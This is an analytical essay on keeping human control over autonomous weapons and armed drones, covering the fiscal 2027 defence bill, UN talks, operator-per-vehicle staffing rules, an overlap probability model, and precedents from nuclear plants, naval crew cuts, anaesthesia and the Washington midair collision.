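The Senate Armed Services Committee put a compromise into its defence bill for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would write the Pentagon's review process into law, along with standards for human judgment, testing requirements and a central place to report incidents. The fullest account, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), reports that most of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts came from Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text.

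The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene, and take manual control if something failed. They would also have to provide enough data for monitoring and record how they selected targets. No AI system could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The requirements described by the Arms Control Association do not specify a number of people, minutes or vehicles per operator.

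The committee also wanted the Pentagon's testing director to make sure that these weapons worked in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request proposed cutting the testing office's funding by two thirds.

The same bill does set numbers elsewhere. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes end strengths for the armed forces and a higher minimum number of amphibious warships. It also includes an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, which could later provide evidence for a staffing rule.

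The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but it stalled in the full Senate. On 14 July, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version, which requires the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft, so the new framework was not yet law.

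### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Campaigners have asked for a stricter standard. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to distinguish real decisions from merely pressing a button. The following year the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, told governments it thought such control required the person in charge to know the situation in the target area, have enough time to think about the target and be able to call off the attack quickly.

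This comes much closer to a staffing rule than the American wording does, because the time needed to think about each target limits how many one operator can handle. But the group did not specify how long "enough time" is, so a government could accept the principle and still argue that 15 seconds was enough.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2025 their negotiators' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. The draft contained no staffing ratio, but it did include possible limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Such limits would affect staffing indirectly by restricting how much one human decision can authorise. A drone that may search two square kilometres for ten minutes will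 probably find fewer targets than one that may search a whole province for a day.

These limits are also easier to check than the quality of someone's judgment, but they apply to each weapon, so one person could still launch 50 drones, each with its own small area and ten-minute limit. The negotiators worked by consensus, so any country could block a stricter text, and under their mandate they were to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026.

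### Civil rules that do set numbers

Since 2016, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for US civil aviation have allowed a person to pilot only one small drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver, so an inspector can check compliance by counting the drones each person is flying.

To get a waiver, an applicant must convince the FAA that the flight can be safe under the conditions attached to it. Companies have used these waivers for light shows, in which one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of drones. The safety case rests mainly on the equipment and the site. The drones follow programmed routes, the software keeps them inside a boundary, and the audience stands at a distance. This is reasonable evidence for a light show, because the pilot does not have to judge each drone separately, but it would be very poor evidence that one person could supervise several armed aircraft.

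The nuclear industry has a more detailed rule. In 1983, four years after operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening inside their reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set minimum numbers of licensed operators for each shift. The table compares the ordinary rule with the staffing the commission later accepted for a plant designed by NuScale, an American developer of small reactors.

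| Plant | Licensed operators per shift | Operators per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| One running reactor | 4 | 4 |
| Two running reactors, one control room | 5 | 2.5 |
| Twelve NuScale reactors, design of 2020 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Twelve NuScale reactors, staffing plan of 2021 | 3 | 0.25 |

The ordinary rule also requires a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, which would mean at least 12 people for the NuScale plant. The commission did not anticipate so many reactors in one control room when it set its numbers. NuScale's reactors are much smaller than conventional ones and can shut down and cool themselves without an operator. The company tested crews in simulated emergencies and measured whether they completed their tasks, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood the state of the plant. The commission then reviewed the results.

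The regulator kept its ordinary minimum as the default and changed it only once the company had evidence from people doing the job. It may not always keep a fixed number, however. A rule proposed in 2026 for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation, according to Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company develops control software for such reactors.

A military test would be harder to design than one for reactor operators. A reactor emergency follows physical laws that engineers can simulate, and no enemy is trying to overload the operators. An enemy who learned that a drone operator could handle four incidents at once might create five.

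### Would a numerical floor help?

The Air Force already uses staffing numbers, such as its minimum of ten pilots per combat line, but sets them in documents that rank below the directive. An officer can cite a number as grounds to refuse an order for more coverage, and an outside auditor can check it without judging what "appropriate" means.

It is hard to decide what a staffing rule should count, because a limit on drones per operator doesn't guarantee enough time to check each target. Suppose the Pentagon allowed no more than four armed drones per operator. If each of the four found one possible target an hour and each check took five minutes, the operator would spend 20 minutes of every hour on checks. If each found ten, careful checks would take 200 minutes, so the operator would have at most 90 seconds for each while still complying with the limit.

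A minimum time per target would deal with this better, but it would be unworkable for missile defence and dangerous for troops who need help immediately. An operator could also wait out the required time without looking at the screen. A minimum number of people per combat line would protect the analysts as well as the pilots, but a service could meet it with 200 people even if very few of them were watching the video.

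Any single limit would also be wrong for many missions. McGrogan and Schneider thought a Predator pilot could manage two aircraft during an incident. That limit would be far too low for Wing's delivery pilots, while Wing's 76 would be too high to constrain armed patrols. As automation improves, an old limit may waste people the force needs elsewhere, and commanders who think a rule is obsolete are more likely to look for ways around it.

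These arguments work well against a single limit for all weapons, but less well against a separate limit for each. The officials who approve a weapon could set the largest number of vehicles per operator, and the smallest supporting team, that had performed well in realistic tests. A service that wanted more vehicles per operator or a smaller team would have to test the new arrangement, as NuScale did. This would only require adding the number of operators and supporting staff to the directive's list of changes that trigger a new senior review.

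The limits would probably have to be secret, since an enemy could use them to plan an attack that overwhelmed the operators, but Congress could still see them in classified reports. Their reliability would depend on the tests used to set them. The Air Force's half-hour surveillance trial in 2023, for example, would not be enough to justify a limit of three armed Reapers per crew.

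## Will budget pressure hollow out human control?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum number of operators, so a service can cut the number and still comply. Some critics of military robots expect exactly that. They fear hollowing out, in which a control standard stays formally in force while the people, time or attention needed to meet it shrink. The argument has five premises:

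1. Operators are costly and scarce.
2. Commanders want to use more vehicles than the available operators can control.
3. Giving each operator more vehicles is the cheapest way to close the gap.
4. Control standards do not forbid it.
5. Operators supervise each vehicle less well as the number of vehicles rises.

If all five are true, supervision of lethal force will weaken without anyone changing a rule. A named human will still supervise every strike, so unchanged rules are not evidence against the argument. Better evidence comes from what the services did when they were short of people and what happens to supervisors who take on more vehicles.

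### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

P. W. Singer, a political scientist who studies military robots, set out most of these steps in *In the Loop?* (2009). He wrote that unmanned systems save personnel only if one person can supervise more of them, and cited an Army plan for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots. But he cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled two drones instead of one. Singer expected the military to respond by giving the machines more autonomy. Jammed radio links and incoming fire would then justify further exceptions to the rule that a human decides.

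Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began his argument with the number of support staff that remote control requires. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012) he argued that the American military wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large robot attack from the ground and the air. Since one soldier cannot steer several robots, the robots would have to make more of the decisions. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011) he predicted that a person would stay somewhere in the loop but that the role would "shrink to vanishingly small". He said in The Engineer's *Developing autonomous fighting machines* that an operator would get "snapshots with the occasional chance of veto".

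*With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, makes the budget argument most explicitly. It combines the forecast that personnel costs would consume the whole defence budget by 2039 with a claim that many robots cost a tenth as much as a soldier in the field. But its main reason for making weapons autonomous is that an enemy could cut their links to human operators.

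Opponents disagree with different parts of the argument. Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy fellow at the Atlantic Council in 2021–22, doubts that automation reduces the number of people needed at all. Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, dispute the assumption that less human control must be worse. Others deny that human control will decrease. Singer quotes the military scholar Eliot Cohen as saying that people "will always want humans in the loop". That may be true, but it does not answer Sharkey, who also expected a human to remain.

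### When two aircraft need the same operator

Suppose each aircraft needs its operator's urgent attention 10 per cent of the time, and one aircraft's needs have no connection with another's. With *n* aircraft, the chance that none needs attention is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The remainder is the chance that two or more need the operator at once:

Overlap = 1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

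For four aircraft, this is 1 − 0.656 − 0.292, or about 5 per cent.

| Aircraft per operator | Chance that two or more need the operator | Overlap per 24 hours | When one aircraft needs the operator, chance that another does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 14 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 27% |
| 8 | 19% | 4 hours 29 minutes | 52% |

The last column is the most relevant to a strike because the other two include the quiet hours. An operator with four aircraft has no overlapping demands 95 per cent of the time, but when one aircraft needs a decision, there is more than a one in four chance that another needs the operator too. A named human still supervises every strike, and a log showing only who approved each one would look the same whether the operator had two aircraft or eight.

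In combat, when one aircraft needs its operator's attention, the others are more likely to need it too. A commander may send several aircraft to the same firefight. Jamming or bad weather can affect all the aircraft in an area, and an enemy who knows how many aircraft an operator can handle can attack in several places to exceed that number.

Suppose battles take up 5 per cent of the time. Each aircraft needs attention for 80 per cent of a battle and about 6 per cent of the remaining time, which keeps the average at 10 per cent. With four aircraft, the chance that two or more need the operator at once rises only from 5 to 7 per cent, but the chance that three or more do rises from 0.4 to 4.2 per cent. With eight aircraft, the chance that two or more need the operator at once falls from 19 to 13 per cent, because demand is concentrated in fewer hours. But the chance that at least four do is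 ten times as high as before.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a backlog of requests for help from Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. The overlap calculation does not account for this because it assumes an operator can deal with the vehicles in any order.

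Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could drive "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Adapting the checks is reasonable for traffic lights if the cars cross safely. An air force with overloaded operators would face similar pressure to reduce the checks on targets.

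Operators can reduce the problem by sharing aircraft. If two people have four independent aircraft each, at least one of them has two or more aircraft needing attention at once about 10 per cent of the time. If they share all eight, an aircraft has to wait only when three or more need attention at once, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. Sharing helps little in a battle where six aircraft need attention at once.

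### The premises and the record

The US Air Force had far too few drone pilots from 2014 to 2017 but no longer reported a shortage in 2024. Cost is a weaker motive than scarcity for giving each operator more vehicles. Halving the crew ratio would barely reduce a combat line's pay bill, and the growth in personnel costs behind the 2039 forecast did not last.

The claim that commanders want too many vehicles has more support, since they requested far more video than the available combat lines could provide. But commanders do not pay for what they request, and the Air Force now appears to have a greater shortage of Reapers than of pilots, at least until cheaper aircraft arrive.

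The premise about control standards is the most secure, although an individual weapon's approval could include a secret limit.

Whether giving each operator more aircraft weakens supervision depends on the work. In simulation, a Predator pilot could manage two aircraft when both were quiet but could not handle two incidents at once, while delivery pilots supervised about 76 drones without strain. Budget pressure does threaten human control of armed drones when a single operator must keep judging decisions. But more people do not guarantee better supervision. Singer describes how the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, after the ship's computer displayed it as a fighter. None of the 18 sailors and officers on the command crew challenged the computer, even though the weapons system was in the mode that gave humans the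 most control.

The weakest premise of the hollowing-out argument is that giving each operator more vehicles is the cheapest option. During its pilot shortage, the Air Force flew fewer lines, paid bonuses and enlarged its school. It did not revive multi-aircraft control, which would have required new control stations. This is the best evidence against the argument, because the shortage was severe and the Air Force already knew about the idea.

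Giving each operator more aircraft could cost less with the next generation of drones. If the Reaper's successor comes with controls for several aircraft, commanders will need little more than an order to assign an operator a third one. One Ukrainian unit, desperately short of soldiers, already has each operator control three attack drones.

Spending less time on each decision is even cheaper than giving each operator more vehicles, because it requires no new equipment. The argument that budget pressure will weaken human control is therefore stronger if it is about attention per decision rather than vehicles per operator, though there is little public evidence of how long reviewers spent on each target in the war with Iran.

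### Objections and replies

Vardiman objects that automation only moves people to other work. A five-inch gun on an American destroyer took 15 to 27 sailors to operate in the Second World War and takes six today. Yet a destroyer still has a crew of 300 to 400, compared with 329 then, because ships have taken on missile defence and other missions. The Air Force's experience supports him, since a Reaper squadron grew after automatic landing arrived.

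This is a good reason to doubt promised savings, but it does not show that supervision will stay the same. The number of people at the gun itself fell by 60 to 78 per cent. Similarly, an air force could move half its drone operators to new aircraft. Its payroll would stay the same, but each aircraft would get half as much human attention.

Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* goes further and argues that systems designed to need fewer operators require more people to support them. But many of those people are maintainers, who take no part in a decision to fire. Extra intelligence analysts would be better evidence against the claim that budget pressure hollows out human control, provided they had time to watch the video and the operator had time to listen to them.

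Anderson and Waxman challenge the idea that weaker human control is necessarily harmful. They argue, in a passage quoted in Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), that trials after the event are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey replies that more civilians could be in danger if nobody were clearly accountable. He also argued that sensors could show that something was a human but little else, though that claim is now badly outdated.

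If machines become better than people at some decisions, a government should be able to show it in tests and then relax the standard openly. Anderson and Waxman's argument could justify that, but not keeping the standard while giving operators too little time to meet it, because the public would still believe that a person was checking.

Commanders also have their own reasons to want careful supervision. Killing civilians can damage a campaign and end an officer's career, as General McChrystal's reprimands after the Uruzgan strike showed. But that incentive depends on leaders who enforce it. Defense Secretary Hegseth later cut back the teams that helped prevent civilian harm. This is an example of hollowing out, because federal law still required a policy on civilian harm, but nobody has shown that budget pressure caused the cuts.

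### Staffing cuts in other safety-critical work

Airlines reduced cockpit crews without abandoning their duty to fly safely. Early Boeing 737s had a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, partly because of the crew-size policy of the pilots' union, ALPA. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union accepted a crew of two only after rigorous testing had shown that it was safe. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) also concluded that a crew of two was safe for the DC-9-80, a new airliner designed for two pilots. The union had jobs to protect, which makes its acceptance of the smaller crew more convincing.

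Several things made this cut safer than most. Automation had taken over much of the flight engineer's work. The regulator approved a minimum crew for each type of aircraft, so an airline could not drop the copilot when money was tight. The two remaining pilots still had only one aircraft to fly. The pressure remains, however. According to a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, proposals for a single pilot often have an economic motive, either to cut pay or to cope with a shortage of pilots.

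The US Navy's experience was much worse. In 2001 it began to cut the crews of its surface ships to save money, under an initiative called optimal manning. According to GAO, by 2010 the Navy had concluded that the cuts were harming readiness and had begun to reverse them. The ships also deteriorated, and GAO found that their total costs went up.

In 2017 two destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, were in separate collisions that killed 17 sailors in total. The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed to the collisions, according to GAO. Some of the sailors steering the *McCain* had come from other ships and had no training on its controls, Navy Times (2021) reports. Crew cuts cannot be the only cause, since the Navy had started to reverse them seven years earlier. But a month before the first collision, GAO had warned that smaller crews might be working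 excessive hours, and that the Navy's method of setting crew sizes left out some of the work on a ship.

The Navy's smaller crews cost more in the end, but the people who chose them expected to save money. The argument that budget pressure will hollow out human control depends only on that expectation. The case also shows that a service can change course, though the Navy took nine years to recognise the problem. By 2023 the average surface ship had 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times (2023).

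Anaesthesia is a closer comparison, because one doctor often supervises several operations at once. The billing rules of Medicare, the American public health insurer, require an anaesthetist to take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to work out how often these stages would overlap. There would have been too few anaesthetists to cover these stages for at least five minutes on 35 per cent of days with two rooms per anaesthetist, and on 99 per cent of days with three.

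These are calculated gaps in supervision, not injuries to patients. They also show that it is misleading to assume each room needs supervision independently of the others, since most gaps came before 8 a.m., when the hospital started many operations at once. Leaving out the early cases and staff breaks reduced the share of days with gaps, for three rooms, from 99 to 14 per cent. An air force cannot stagger enemy attacks the way a hospital can stagger its first operations.

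*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) compared 578,815 operations at 23 American hospitals. When the anaesthetist covered more than one and up to two overlapping operations, 5.06 per cent of patients died or had a major complication within 30 days. The figure was 5.75 per cent when the anaesthetist covered more than three and up to four, or about one more patient in 145. The researchers matched patients with similar risks, but busy hospitals may differ in other ways the records do not capture. The effect is modest, perhaps because another trained person stays with each patient throughout.

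Some hospitals have spread surgeons in the same way. Junior surgeons start the routine parts of an operation, and one senior surgeon moves between two theatres for the critical parts instead of waiting between cases. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without accepting liability. A schedule designed to save a surgeon's time can therefore be expensive, although the settlements do not prove that the practice harmed patients.

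### Repeal, reinterpretation and compliance on paper

A standard can lose its force if a government repeals it openly, officials reinterpret it, or people comply with it only on paper.

Open repeal is the easiest to see, since it would take the form of a new directive or law that removed the requirement for human judgment or exempted a whole class of weapons. The Pentagon set a small example in 2023, when it dropped a clause on lost communications from its directive. Budget pressure alone is unlikely to cause repeal, because a service can cut its staff under the existing wording. Jamming and the speed of combat are more likely causes, since an operator who cannot reach a weapon cannot supervise it at any staffing level.

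Reinterpretation leaves the main rule unchanged but loosens how it is applied in lower-level documents and everyday practice. Washington's National Airport is a clear example. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although the tower had separate positions for them. Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, traces how the tower's policy on the helicopter position had changed while controllers' duty to keep aircraft apart stayed the same. In 2016 the policy was that the position "must be open". By 2023 it was that the two positions "must normally be decombined" (separated), and in 2024 "must" became "should".

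In the 20 minutes before the midair collision at DCA, one controller working the combined aeroplane and helicopter positions handled between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). He said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" around the time he had ten. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had 12. If the positions had been separate, he would have had seven aeroplanes and a colleague would have had the five helicopters. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes.

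The tower was below its target staffing level, but Homendy says enough people were on duty that the supervisor could have opened both positions. The supervisor also had no tool or guidance for judging the risk as it changed, according to another NTSB presentation on the collision (2026). One person can therefore end up with too many aircraft through habit and convenience even when colleagues are available, and a larger budget for drone operators would not prevent that.

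For armed drones, signs of reinterpretation would appear in flying manuals, training courses and local orders. "Must" might become "should", one approval might start to cover a group of targets, or the list of critical phases in which someone must fill a Reaper's second seat might get shorter. Epstein and Dexter's colleagues made a similar suggestion, that an anaesthetist need not be in the room for straightforward cases with an experienced nurse, as long as the anaesthetist was immediately available. Looser rules may be sensible in medicine and might be for drones too, but that depends on whether anyone measured the effect before the rule changed.

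Budget pressure is most likely to produce compliance on paper, because nobody has to decide on it. The rule and its official meaning stay the same, but people no longer have the time or practice to do what it requires. After the 2017 collisions, the Navy told its commanders to manage fatigue, and its surface fleet's standard is at least 7.5 hours a day available for sleep. With the Navy's policy in force, sailors had an average of 6.26 hours available and slept for 5.25, HSToday reports. GAO had earlier found, also while the policy was in force, that only about 14 per cent of recently deployed officers got the recommended seven hours or more.

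The Navy's failure was visible because the Navy had set a numerical standard and somebody had measured how much sailors slept. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no such number, so evidence that compliance existed only on paper would have to come from operating records. The most useful records would show how much time passed between an operator first seeing a target and the approval to attack it. Others would show how many aircraft needed the same operator at once, and how many operators had been excused from training, as pilots at Creech were in 2014.

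Inspectors could also look at how often operators reject the computer's proposals, but rejections may fall because the software has improved or because the operators have stopped checking. A service could find out which by planting false targets in its exercises and counting how many the operators catch, with each operator handling the same number of aircraft and the same pace of decisions as in combat.
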